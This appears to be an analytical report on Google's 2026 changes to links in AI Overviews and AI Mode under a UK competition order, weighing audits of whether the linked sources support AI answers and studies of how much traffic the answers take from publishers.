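Four weeks before the order, Google vice-president Budaraju (2026) announced five changes to AI Overviews and AI Mode in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*. Budaraju named no countries and did not say how many answers would change.

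Google began suggesting further reading at the end of many answers. Someone who asks how cities have added green space might see links to a case study of a restored stream in Seoul and a report on New York's High Line park. These links can help publishers of long, specialised articles. But they lead to new angles on the topic, so they do little to show where the answer came from.

Google also began putting a "Subscribed" label on links to news publications that the reader subscribes to. In Google's example, some of the articles in an answer about free children's events in Nashville carry the label. The label appears only for readers who have linked their subscriptions to Google, and Google offers publishers a form to learn how to help readers do this. The label may help a newspaper keep its subscribers, but it does nothing for free sites.

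The third change adds previews of what people have written on forums and social media. A reader who wants to photograph the northern lights might see a photography forum's advice on exposure time, with a link that names the forum. Google also began to show the creator's name or handle beside such links, so readers learn who wrote the words. Google announced nothing similar for news journalists in the post.

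The change most relevant to the order was an increase in inline links. In Google's example, an answer about cycling down the California coast links to a Pacific coast guide next to the point about terrain, and to a blog post with training tips next to the point about daily mileage. Readers can now tell which page goes with which claim, and a small site that is good on one detail has a chance of a link beside that detail.

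The last change was a preview for inline links on desktop computers. When a reader holds the mouse pointer over a link, a small box shows the name of the site or the title of the page. In an answer about renewing a passport, for example, the box shows that a link leads to the US State Department. Google explained that people may hesitate to click when they aren't sure where a link leads. The preview requires a mouse, so it doesn't help readers on phones.

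Google had already tested some of these changes. Barry Schwartz noted in Search Engine Land's *Google updates links within AI Overviews & AI Mode* that Google had been testing the hover previews in February. The creator names had also appeared in earlier tests, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Improves Links Within AI Mode & AI Overviews In 5 Ways* (2026).

### Preferred Sources and other labels

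On 27 May, Google extended Preferred Sources to AI Overviews and AI Mode, where links to sites that people have chosen now carry a "Preferred" label. Google already used this label in Top Stories, its box of news headlines. People had selected more than 345,000 different sources by that date, according to Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content*.

Any site that publishes fresh content is eligible, so both gardening blogs and newspapers can benefit. But a site first has to persuade its readers to change a setting, which favours sites that already have a loyal audience.

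Readers could also easily miss the label. Android Central's *Google is giving a big credibility upgrade to AI overviews in Search* reported that it seemed to appear only when people hovered over the sources or looked at the panel on the right.

It is also unclear whether choosing a site makes Google more likely to link to it. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests Preferred Sources Label In AI Mode Citations* (2026) raised this question on 20 May, after a user spotted the label in a test. Google might have added the link because the reader preferred the site, or it might have labelled a link that everyone would see. A week later, Google announced that people would be able to "easily spot" links from sources they had selected. That sounds more like labelling existing links than adding new ones.

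Google announced two carousels in the same post. One shows recent articles when someone asks about a developing topic and highlights the reader's Preferred Sources. The other shows posts from forums and social media. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode & AI Overviews Add Preferred Sources & New Carousel* reported that both were for AI Mode and AI Overviews.

Google also expanded its "Highly Cited" badge, which marks articles that many other stories have cited, and began to show when an article refers to one of them. This could help when a newspaper does an investigation and Google links to a blog that repeated it, a problem the order leaves open. However, Google announced the badge for article links on the results page, not for links inside AI answers, where it would help the newspaper more.

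### News headlines inside the answer

The news carousel reached most searchers after the order and partly repaired damage AI Overviews had done. Google had mostly kept AI Overviews away from breaking news. By March 2026 they were appearing above such stories more often and pushing Top Stories down the page, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *AI Overviews Showing For Breaking News More Often And Above Top Stories* (2026).

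On 29 June, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Begins Rollout Of Top Stories Carousel In AI Overviews* (2026) reported that some searchers were seeing Top Stories inside the AI Overview. Google confirmed on 17 July that the feature was fully live on mobile devices in the US, and UK searchers were seeing it by the end of the month. In *Google adds Top Stories links to many news-related AI summaries*, Tobitt (2026) describes searching for "Burnham social care" on 30 July and getting a one-sentence introduction from Google, followed by articles from the BBC, the Guardian and Caring Times. In a second search, about the sentencing of a funeral director, the most visible links were again to the BBC and the Guardian.

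The best figures come from NewzDash, a company that tracks how news sites appear in search results. *Top Stories in AI Overviews* (Shehata, 2026) covers trending news searches for which Google showed Top Stories. Google placed the headlines inside the AI Overview in 17.5% of these results in the UK and 15.5% in the US. NewzDash tracked more than 40 countries and found the feature only in those two. According to Tobitt, its analysis covered more than 17 million Top Stories over the 30 days to 28 July.

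Out of 1,000 such results pages in the UK, about 175 had the headlines inside the AI Overview. The other 825 may include pages with no AI Overview, so the figures don't show how often Google moves the headlines into the Overview when there is one. They also leave out searches that produced no Top Stories.

The share varied a good deal by subject. It was 35% in the US and 32% in the UK for entertainment news, 32% and 19% for world news, and under 2% and zero for health. Shehata offers several possible reasons, such as how sensitive a topic is or which sources are available, but says the data cannot explain the differences.

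NewzDash found that Google showed Top Stories either inside the AI Overview or in the usual separate box, never in both places on the same page, so publishers did not gain an extra set of links. Headlines inside the AI Overview are better placed because readers no longer have to scroll past the summary to see them. But AI Overviews appeared less often for breaking news in early 2026, so some of this gain only restores what publishers had lost since then.

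The better position may also give sites a reason to stay in AI answers. Shehata expects a site that uses Google's opt-out control to lose its place in the embedded carousel, although Google has not confirmed this. The site would still qualify for the separate Top Stories box, but Google might not show that box for the same search.

Google later extended the news carousels to AI Mode, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Also Gains Link Carousels For Developing Topics* (2026) reported on 26 August.

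### The October redesign

Google announced its largest set of link changes since the order on 15 October. In *More ways to connect with the web from Search*, Budaraju (2026) promised "clearer links, context about sources, and more". The phrase "clearer links" resembles the wording of the order, which requires Google to attribute content "clearly".

Google said it would again increase the number of inline links in AI Overviews and AI Mode. It also said it would place them "higher up in responses more frequently", as quoted by Li (2026) in *Google AI Mode and AI Overview updates work to elevate links*. Position matters because people may stop reading once they find what they need and never reach a later link.

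The suggested reading at the end of some answers, now headed "Dive Deeper", got small pictures and a design Google described as "more clickable". The news carousels spread to more regions and languages. According to *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites* (Gangwar, 2026), they also began to prioritise articles from the reader's Preferred Sources. A reader's choice can therefore affect which articles appear prominently in the carousels, as well as how Google labels them.

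Google was only testing some of the other features, including one that puts links to official websites in a separate section at the top of an AI Mode answer. *Google Updates Links In AI Mode & AI Overviews Again* (Schwartz, 2026) described this as one or two links to the "right web page" and showed an example about an airline refund. Schwartz listed it as something Google will do, but Gangwar said clearly that it was a test. The feature would mainly help airlines, government departments and other organisations that people were already trying to reach. A consumer magazine with a good guide to refunds would probably gain little.

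In another test, people could click the names of creators and publishers on videos in AI Mode. The names lead to a "Search profile", a page on Google, so readers must click again to reach the publisher's own site. Search profiles were available only in the US, for creators with a sizeable following, so the UK order did not yet affect them. If Google brought them to the UK, the CMA would have to decide whether a link to another Google page gives people a "clear means" of reaching the publisher's content.

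The profiles are part of a wider problem with counting links. Three weeks earlier, Southern (2026) had pointed out in *Google AI Overviews Have More Links, But Not All Reach The Web* that some links inside AI Overviews keep the reader on Google. An answer can therefore gain links without giving readers more ways to reach publishers.

Google made more announcements on 1 December, about data for site owners rather than the links that searchers see. Southern (2026), in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*, reported that Search Console had begun showing clicks and click-through rates for AI answers, and that groups of related queries and a figure for impression share would follow. Site owners were also getting a dashboard that combines their web, social and video results, according to Schwartz (2026), in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression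 Share Data*.

### Do answers contain more links?

Google said in May, June and October that it had added inline links or would add more, but it gave no numbers. The German trade site Dr. Web noted this omission in the headline of its report on the October changes, *Google setzt mehr Links in AI Overviews und AI Mode* (Seyfferth, 2026). Outsiders have counted links, but their counts don't allow a good comparison between the periods before and after the order.

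Older counts give a rough baseline. The Keyword reported a study that found an average of 8.9 clickable links per AI Overview. It also cited figures from Authoritas, a search analytics company, of 10.75 links in March 2024 and 9.52 that August. These figures count all the links in an answer, so they don't show whether a link sat beside the sentence it supported or in a panel that few people opened.

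The number of links also depends on the length of the answer. Southern reported that AI Overviews of under 600 characters cited about five sources, while those of over 6,600 characters cited about 28. At those lengths, the short answers have roughly one source per 120 characters and the long ones one per 236. Google could therefore increase the number of links per answer by making answers longer, even if the links became more spread out.

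In September 2026, Malte Landwehr of the analytics company Peec AI published a chart in which the share of AI Overviews with external links in the answer jumped from almost 0% to over 25%. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Showing More External Links*, reported the figure but wrote that it "doesn't 'feel' right", and disclosed a small investment in Peec AI.

The starting point of almost 0% is odd, because Google had said in May that it was adding inline links. Perhaps the earlier links opened a panel or another Google page, so Peec AI did not count them as external, though the chart alone doesn't establish this. If that is the reason, the jump would be a real improvement for publishers, because readers could reach their sites with fewer clicks.

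Peec AI also measured where the links appear. The share of AI Overviews with their first inline link in the opening third of the text fell from 76.8% on 21 September to 51.8% on 20 November. David Konitzny, who published the data, saw noticeable drops around 9 October and 30 October. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Pushing Links In AI Overviews Further Down The AI-Generated Answer*, found the decline "pretty wild" given how often Google's executives say they love linking to the web. Google had announced on 15 October that links would appear higher up more often.

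Peec AI's figures are hard to reconcile. If 76.8% of all AI Overviews had an early inline link in late September, it is unclear why the company had just reported external links in little more than 25%. Either many inline links don't lead directly to other websites, or Konitzny calculated the 76.8% using only the answers that had an inline link.

If Konitzny did count that way, the share could have fallen without any link moving down. Suppose 100 answers have inline links, and 77 of them have the first one near the top. Google then adds inline links to 60 more answers, but only 10 of these have one near the top. 87 answers now have an early link, up from 77, but the share has dropped from 77% to 54%. In that case, Google could truthfully say that early links had become more frequent.

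Google may also have moved links down, or its answers may have changed in some other way. Schwartz does not report how many answers Peec AI checked or which countries they came from. The data gives good reason to doubt that links became more prominent in autumn 2026, but it is too weak to show that they became less prominent. Google could clear up much of the confusion by publishing the average number of links to outside websites and how far down the answer the first one appears.

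### How far did the order cause the changes?

The table lists the changes in date order. Where it gives no country, Google or the trade press announced the change without naming one.

| Date | Change | Where | Who gains most | Before or after 3 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Updated links | AI Mode | Linked sites in general | Before |
| 6 May 2026 | Further reading at the end of answers | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Publishers of in-depth articles | Before |
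| 6 May 2026 | "Subscribed" labels | AI Overviews and AI Mode | News publishers with subscribers | Before |
| 6 May 2026 | Forum and social media previews with names | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Forums and individual creators | Before |
| 6 May 2026 | More inline links | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Sites that support a specific point | Before |
| 6 May 2026 | Hover previews | Desktop only | Sites whose names readers recognise | Before |
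| 27 May 2026 | "Preferred" labels | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Sites with loyal readers | Before |
| June and July 2026 | Top Stories inside the answer | AI Overviews in the US and UK; fully live on US mobile by 17 July | News publishers | After, but announced before |
| 26 August 2026 | News carousels | AI Mode | News publishers | After, but announced before |
| 15 October 2026 | More inline links, placed higher | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Sites that support a specific point | After |
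| 15 October 2026 | Pictures on the links at the end | Some AI answers | Publishers of in-depth articles | After |
| 15 October 2026 | Wider release of news carousels | More regions and languages | News publishers outside the first markets | After |
| 15 October 2026 | Official links at the top (test) | AI Mode | Companies and public bodies | After |
| 15 October 2026 | Clickable names on videos (test) | AI Mode; profiles only in the US | Video creators | After |

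Google's December and May changes, which include all the link features in its June post, came too early for the order to have required them. Google had also announced the Top Stories carousel a week before the order, although the carousel can look like a response to it.

But the CMA had been consulting on an attribution rule since January, and the inline links and hover previews of 6 May fit its draft well. Google could also cite them when it argued that the rule was unnecessary. The dates are consistent with Google having acted early, either to meet the rule or to prevent it.

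The changes are just as consistent with Google having acted for reasons other than the UK ruling. It was already changing the links in AI Mode before the CMA published its draft, and it needs publishers to keep supplying pages. Publishers outside the UK were also complaining about lost traffic.

Where Google launched each feature also suggests that the order was not the main reason for the new links. Google first tested the opt-out control with site owners in the UK, as one would expect of a response to a UK regulator. But it did not limit the May link changes to the UK, and when it confirmed that Top Stories was fully live in AI Overviews, it was referring to mobile searches in the US. This evidence isn't conclusive, because one design for every country may be easier to run than a special version for Britain. The UK was also one of only two countries where NewzDash found Top Stories inside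 AI Overviews, though that could reflect the size of its market.

The October changes are the ones the order is most likely to have influenced. Google announced them seven weeks before the attribution duty took effect, and more inline links in higher positions would help it show it had taken "reasonable steps". But they also continued work Google had begun in May, and several had little to do with attribution.

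The order's influence is easier to see in what Google told site owners than in the link changes, none of which matches a legal deadline as closely. When Schwartz pressed Google for click data in mid-October, it said only that it would introduce more metrics "over time". It began to provide that data on 1 December, two days before the order's duty to provide data took effect. In November, Google published its explanation of how it chooses links, which the order also required.

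## Do the links lead to pages that support the answer?

They usually do, but the error rate depends on the questions and on how strictly researchers check. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that the linked pages didn't support 11% of the claims in answers to trending searches. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) found that, for health questions, the pages didn't support about 43% of the linked claims the researchers could check.

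The order requires attribution to be accurate as well as clear. Google can get this wrong by linking a sentence to a page that doesn't support it, using a page without linking to it, or linking to a site that copied or summarised a story instead of the newspaper that reported it. Anyone can open the links to check whether they support the answer, but outsiders can't see which pages the model used, so they know much less about the other two errors.

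### How researchers check the links

Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang set out the basic method in a 2023 study, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. Researchers now usually first split an answer into claims that each state one fact. For example, "Heat pumps can work in old houses, but insulation matters" becomes two claims. They then read the linked pages and decide whether the pages support each claim.

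Checking the linked pages against the answer produces two measures: citation recall, the share of claims that the linked pages support, and citation precision, the share of links that support the claim they accompany. Later researchers automated the checking with language models, as *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) describes.

Suppose an AI Overview about heat pumps makes 10 claims and has 12 links.

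- One claim has no link.
- Two claims have one link each, and neither page supports its claim.
- The other seven claims share 10 links. Nine of these support the claim beside them, and every claim has at least one that does.

The linked pages support 7 of the 10 claims, so recall is 70%. Nine of the 12 links lead to pages that support the claims they are attached to, so precision is 75%. A researcher who leaves out the claim without a link would report that 7 of 9 claims, or 78%, have support. One who requires every claim to be supported would mark the answer as a failure.

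*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a more detailed method to audit AI search engines and research agents. It builds one grid of the pages each statement cites and another of the pages that support it. Comparing the two can show that a sentence has the wrong link even though another page on the answer's list contains the fact.

### Three audits of AI Overviews

Xu and colleagues ran the largest of the three audits. They entered 55,393 trending searches into Google in the US between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and got 7,583 AI Overviews. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split the answers into claims and compare 98,020 of them with the linked pages.

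It found clear support for 84.6% of the claims and looser support for another 4.4%. Another 7.0% of the claims did not appear on any linked page. For example, one answer said tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, but none of its linked pages mentioned AXS. At least one linked page contradicted a further 2.7%, including a claim that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. According to the source, the mission would only loop around the Moon. For the remaining 1.4%, the sources disagreed with one another.

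In 42% of the answers, every claim was supported. If unsupported claims were spread at random, only about 22% of answers with the average 13 claims would have none. Unsupported claims therefore seem to cluster in particular answers, although short answers also raise the share that have none.

Agnoli and colleagues asked Google much harder questions. On 16–18 September 2026 they sent it 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, a set that OpenAI developed to test AI models. An automated checker called HallOumi found support for 47.1% of the linked statements it could assess. People who rechecked a sample of 100 were more lenient, so the researchers adjusted the estimate to 56.7%, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. In one case, Google told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages advised.

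Another 20.8% of all statements in these answers were factual but had no link. If these count as unsupported, as they do in the 70% figure for the heat-pump answer, only about 40% of the factual statements that could be checked were supported.

The AI company Oumi carried out the third audit for the New York Times, using short, difficult factual questions from the SimpleQA test. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports that 91% of the 1,609 answers Oumi could assess were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the linked sources. Of the individual claims in the answers, 67% were supported.

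| Audit | Answers checked | What each claim was compared with | Claims without support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 7,491, on trending searches | Every readable page linked in the answer | 11% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 3,474, on health questions | The pages linked to that statement | About 43% of linked claims |
| Webb (Oumi) | 1,609, on difficult factual questions | The passages that Google's links pointed to | 33% |

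Oumi also compared answers to the same 158 questions before and after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, but answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. The Decoder reported that the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56%, but in Oumi's chart those figures are shares of all 158 answers. Among correct answers alone, the share rose from about 42% to 60%. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to treat better answers as proof of better links.

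### Why the results differ so much

The studies disagree most on health. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of health claims, the best result of any subject, while Agnoli and colleagues found support for little more than half. The higher figure comes from only 74 AI Overviews, all prompted by trending searches. The HealthBench questions that Agnoli and colleagues used averaged 44 words and often described complicated cases. Length alone doesn't explain the gap, though, because their main results held when they looked only at the shorter questions.

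The audits also used different tests. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page linked in the answer, so a claim could pass even if the page linked beside it didn't support it. Their 11% is therefore weak evidence of whether inline links are in the right places, and a stricter test would probably find more errors.

Other choices may have made the 11% too high. The researchers did not read pages on social media and video sites, so they could not count any support those pages gave. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in answers that linked to them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts had also often changed before the researchers' program read the page. When two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts, they agreed with 98.

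Oumi's test was stricter in a way that could be unfair to Google. It compared claims only with the passages the links pointed to and the page's title and address, so a fact further down the page could count as missing. Oumi also sells tools for building models that do this kind of checking, so it has an interest in showing that they are needed.

Xu and colleagues provide the best estimate for everyday searches because their sample is the largest and the closest to what people type, although more than half of their searches were about sport. Agnoli and colleagues are a better guide to long questions where a mistake could do harm.

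All three audits tested AI Overviews, not AI Mode, and the two university teams used US searches. They also came before the attribution duty took effect and before November, when, according to Schwartz, Google put a newer model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, into Search. The audits therefore cannot show whether Google now complies with the UK order.

### Google's reply

According to Webb, a Google spokesperson objected that SimpleQA does not represent what people search for and that some of its official answers are wrong. Google prefers a version it has checked itself, which contains about a quarter of the questions. Webb replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about 3% of each other.

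Google has a good point about unusual questions, but errors in the official answers affect only the measure of correctness, not the 67% figure. A researcher can compare a sentence with the linked page without knowing the right answer.

Google has also said that AI Overviews generally don't "hallucinate", or make things up, in the ways that other AI products might. Xu and colleagues offer some evidence for this, citing a 2025 evaluation of language models with web access in which 50% to 90% of statements were not fully supported. That evaluation used different questions and methods, so the comparison is rough.

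Google is more cautious on its help page, where it says AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes" and tells people to click the links and check important information elsewhere. Its November document for site owners covers the checks it runs before showing an answer and its continuing evaluation afterwards, but the order doesn't require it to publish error rates.

### Pages that Google used but did not credit

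Google looks for supporting pages after the model has written the answer, so a link can support a sentence without being its source. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) notes the same problem in AI citations more generally.

Agnoli and colleagues found that answers with better-supported statements were no more accurate by doctors' standards, and that the 320 answers without links that they graded scored about as well as the rest. The model may have relied on what it learned in training, Google may have found the links after the answer was written, or the sources may have been out of date. The researchers could not tell which.

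Statements without links are the most visible sign of missing credit. About 9% of the health answers had no links, and the share rose to 17.6% for the highest-risk questions. But a missing link doesn't prove that Google used someone's page to write the answer, since the fact may have come from the model's training.

Resoneo (2026), a search-optimisation firm, recorded data from Web Guide, Google's experimental page of grouped links, for the query "what is a sd card". Google considered 45 pages and analysed 21 in depth. It cited 14 of those in its text and never cited the other 7. This is one query in a different product, and the 7 pages may have added nothing. But an audit of missing credit would need this kind of record. Google holds it for AI Overviews, and the CMA notes that it can use formal powers to gather evidence.

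### Copies credited in place of the original

None of the three audits can detect when an answer credits a page that repeats someone else's reporting instead of the original source. If a blog accurately repeats a newspaper's findings, a link to the blog supports the sentence, so the researchers count it as a success.

Lists of the most-linked sites provide only indirect evidence. In the answers collected by Xu and colleagues, YouTube, Wikipedia, Facebook and Instagram received the most links, about 17% between them. *Google AI cites social media 52% more, ChatGPT 44% less* (Goodwin, 2026) reports that YouTube also came first in a study by the analytics company Semrush. Some of these links may lead to copied reporting, but others may lead to a news organisation's own video. Social media and similar platforms made up 14% of the links in AI Overviews, compared with 50% in the ordinary results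 on the same pages.

A proper test would involve asking Google about the findings of stories known to have a single original reporter, and counting how often it links to the original. Studies of chatbots have come closer to this. Xu and colleagues cite an audit in which ChatGPT Search confidently misattributed material in most cases tested. Fortune (2025) reported on a Columbia University study of how AI search tools cite sources, which found that every tool except Microsoft's Copilot was more likely to answer wrongly than to admit its limits. Neither result can substitute for a test of AI Overviews.

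### What a more visible link would reveal

A more visible link would help most with unsupported claims, if the reader opens it. Many of Google's links point to a particular passage, which makes checking quicker and contradictions easy to spot. Confirming that a page never mentions a claim takes longer, because the reader has to look through the whole page.

A prominent link could make people who don't click it more likely to trust an unsupported answer. Agnoli and colleagues cite research showing that people trust AI answers more when the answers include citations. A large logo beside an unsupported claim would also attach the publisher's name to something it never wrote.

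Links beside each sentence would make it easier to notice an unlinked claim. The reader still would not know whose page was missing, although the page's owner might recognise the figures or wording.

A claim can be false even when the linked page supports it. *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images*, by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes AI Overviews that repeated false claims from social media about video clips. Google blamed the underlying search results, which had matched the images to posts containing false information. A clear link to such a post would attribute the claim accurately and at least let readers see how weak the source was.

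Even readers who open the link will find it harder to notice that the credited page is a copy unless it names the newspaper that did the reporting.

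## How much traffic do AI answers take from publishers?

When an AI Overview appears, people click through to other websites about 40% less often, according to the best experiment so far. Google shows AI Overviews on fewer than half of searches, so the loss across all searches is smaller, probably about 15% in the US. Some of the larger figures that publishers and journalists quote cover only the top search result, and others include losses that AI did not cause.

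### The Pew study

The most familiar figures come from Pew Research Center (2025), a US research organisation that analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Participants had installed software that recorded the pages they visited. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) later described the method in full.

The participants made 91,121 visits to Google results pages. On 10 and 11 April the researchers collected the results pages for the same searches and found AI Overviews on about 18% of them. They then checked what participants had done after each visit.

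| What people did next | With an AI Overview | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a link in the AI Overview | 1% | Not applicable |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The remaining visits led to another Google search or to a site that wasn't in the results. All the percentages are shares of visits to a results page, not click-through rates.

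The 1% figure may be slightly too low. The researchers counted clicks only on the first three links in an AI Overview, the only ones Google highlighted on a computer until the user asked for more. They also collected the pages up to six weeks after the original searches, so some people may have seen a different page from the one the researchers analysed.

Chapekis and her co-authors say their data cannot show whether AI Overviews cause people to click less, because Google decides which searches get an overview. Google showed overviews more often for long queries and for questions, and people may click less after such searches anyway. Fortune (2025), however, wrote that web creators now seemed to "have their proof" that AI Overviews were taking their clicks.

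Suppose people click a result after 5% of quick factual questions and 20% of other searches, whether or not they see an AI Overview. If Google shows an AI Overview for 80 out of 100 quick questions and 20 out of 100 other searches, people will click a result on 8% of the search pages with an AI Overview and 17% of those without. That gap is larger than the one Pew found, although the AI Overviews in this example have no effect on clicks.

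The researchers tried to correct for this by controlling for the query's length, whether it was a question, whether it had both a noun and a verb, and each person's habits. The odds of a click were still roughly half as high when an AI Overview appeared. But these controls cannot distinguish "what time is sunset in Leeds" from "what hotel is best in Leeds". Both are six-word questions, but only the first has an answer that fits in one line.

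The comparison also changes as Google adds AI Overviews to more searches. The marketing agency Seer Interactive found that click-through rates on informational searches without AI Overviews rose from 2.93% to 3.97% in 2025. It suggested that the searches left in this group come from people more likely to click. If so, the gap in click-through rates between searches with and without AI Overviews can widen even when nobody's behaviour changes.

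### Experiments that hid the AI Overview

A randomised experiment avoids this problem because researchers choose at random who sees AI Overviews, instead of leaving the choice to Google. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 people in the US who used Chrome on a computer. For 374 of them, a browser extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the rest used AI Mode. More than 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure if they had.

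Those two groups made 70,132 searches in two weeks, and about 42% of them triggered an AI Overview. People who saw it clicked on outside websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times when the extension hid it. That is a fall of 38%, which the researchers later revised to 39.8%. They counted clicks from anywhere on the page, so the result includes visits that came through links in the AI Overview.

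These searches ended without a click to an outside site 72% of the time with the AI Overview and 54% of the time without it. When a search didn't trigger an AI Overview, the two groups clicked at nearly the same rate, which is good evidence that the AI Overviews caused the difference.

The fall in clicks came almost entirely from searches with the AI Overview at the top of the page, where Google put it more than 80% of the time. On those searches, the AI Overview reduced clicks per search from 0.60 to 0.32. AI Overviews lower on the page made no measurable difference. But Google chooses the position, so the searches with a lower AI Overview may have differed in other ways.

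These results suggest that AI Overviews remove roughly 15% of total clicks across searches like the ones in the experiment. Of 100 such searches, 42 would trigger an AI Overview. Those 42 would produce about 26 clicks without the AI Overviews and 16 with them. The other 58 would produce about 37 clicks either way, so the total would fall from about 63 clicks to 53.

The experiment didn't cover phones, lasted only two weeks for each person, and used paid volunteers, who may search differently from the general public. But *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) cites a second randomised experiment, by Wang and colleagues, that also found a fall of about 40% on searches with AI Overviews.

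Google has run its own randomised trial. The CMA reported in its consultation document that clicks to publishers' sites fell when Google showed an AI Overview, but it removed the percentage from the published version, along with a separate figure for the UK. It described the effect of Google's AI services on publishers' traffic as "significant".

Other UK evidence is thin. *Google's AI Overviews are hurting clicks* (2025) links to a report of a 56% drop in click-through rate at MailOnline, the Daily Mail's website. A 56% drop in that rate does not mean that MailOnline lost 56% of its visits from Google.

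### Where the 58% figure comes from

Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, published *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%* in February 2026. Many reports repeat the 58% figure, which applies only to the page that ranks first in the ordinary results, and only on searches with an AI Overview.

Ahrefs studied 150,000 search terms that triggered AI Overviews and 150,000 informational terms that didn't. It used Search Console data to compare their desktop click-through rates in December 2023, before the wide release of AI Overviews, with those in December 2025.

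Click-through rates had also fallen on search terms without AI Overviews. Ahrefs assumed that rates on the terms with AI Overviews would have fallen at the same pace if the overviews had never appeared. According to PPC Land, this gave an expected click-through rate of 3.7% for the top result. The actual rate was 1.6%, or 58% lower based on unrounded figures.

In Ahrefs' first study, in April 2025, the average click-through rate for the top result fell from 7.3% to 2.6%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are quietly draining clicks from top sites*. That is a drop of 64%, but after allowing for the decline elsewhere, Ahrefs linked a drop of only 34.5% to AI Overviews.

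The method still can't prove that AI Overviews caused the lower rate. Google chose which terms got AI Overviews, and other changes to its results pages over the two years may have affected those terms more than the rest. Ahrefs wrote in the study that AI Overviews "correlate" with the lower rate, but in the headline of a later press release it claimed that they caused websites to lose "58% of Their Clicks".

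The 58% figure is fairly close to the experimental evidence for the top result. Agarwal and Sen found that clicks on the first ordinary result fell from 0.23 to 0.12 per search, about 48%, when an AI Overview appeared at the top of the page. Results further down lost fewer clicks. A publisher that applies the 58% figure to all its Google traffic will therefore greatly overestimate the effect, unless nearly all its visitors come from first-place rankings on searches with AI Overviews.

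### Google's case

Google disputes that AI has caused a large fall in traffic. In August 2025 its head of Search wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025) that total clicks from ordinary search results to websites had been "relatively stable" over the previous year. Reid also said Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning visits where people don't quickly return to the results.

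Reid's explanation was that people search more often and ask longer questions when they have AI Overviews, and that the pages show more links. Someone who asks when the next full moon is may not need to visit a website, but people researching a purchase may read the summary first and then visit a site more interested in what it offers.

Google published almost no data to support these claims. Reid gave no click totals, no percentage for the increase in quality clicks and no breakdown by country or type of site. The click data that site owners got in December 2026 doesn't show how many visits Google sends to websites overall.

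In July 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI Overviews were driving "over 10% more queries" of the types that show them, according to *Google's AI Overviews are hurting clicks*. A 10% increase is far too small to make up for the fall in clicks in the experiment. If people click 0.38 times per search instead of 0.61, they would have to make about 60% more searches to produce the same number of clicks. With 10% more, clicks would still be down by about 31%.

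Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how often the two groups searched, so their study doesn't support the idea that extra searches replace the lost clicks. It doesn't disprove Pichai's figure either, because two weeks may be too short for people to change their habits.

Agarwal and Sen also tested Google's claim about quality, reporting in a later article that visitors stayed on websites about as long, and left quickly about as often, whether or not they had seen an AI Overview. If AI Overviews mainly removed low-value visits, the remaining visits should have been better on average. The researchers did not measure subscriptions or purchases, so some sites could still be getting more valuable visitors.

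Google has since argued that the lost visits are mostly "bounce clicks", where people leave a page almost at once. The blogger McKaye counted three times that Reid made this argument without publishing data. Google could test the argument by releasing figures on how long people stay on websites after searches with and without AI Overviews.

Reid's main claim could still be true, because total clicks can stay level while clicks per search fall if the number of searches grows. But the total covers shops, forums and video sites as well as publishers, and Reid acknowledged that some sites were losing traffic while others gained it. A stable total would therefore not show that newspapers or reference sites had kept their readers.

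Google's claim about stable clicks is also out of date, because it predates most of the growth in AI Overviews. Liu cites figures from the analytics company Similarweb showing AI Overviews on 43% of US searches by July 2026, up from 15% a year earlier.

### Other reasons for falling traffic

Publishers' search traffic was falling before AI Overviews existed. Business Insider lost 55% of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. Google released AI Overviews to everyone in the US in May 2024, so they can't explain the losses in the first two years.

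*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) shows how much other causes can affect traffic. The study compared about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in German, and made a similar comparison with French. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US, where AI Overviews became standard in May 2024. Most readers of the German and French editions were in countries that didn't get AI Overviews by default until 2025.

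After May 2024, average monthly visits from search engines fell by about 16% for the English articles and by 11% for the German ones. The German decline suggests that most of the English decline would have happened without AI Overviews, perhaps because of the time of year or a general fall in search traffic. After allowing for this, the researchers estimated that AI Overviews reduced English Wikipedia's search traffic by 5.45%, or by 4.82% when they compared English with French instead.

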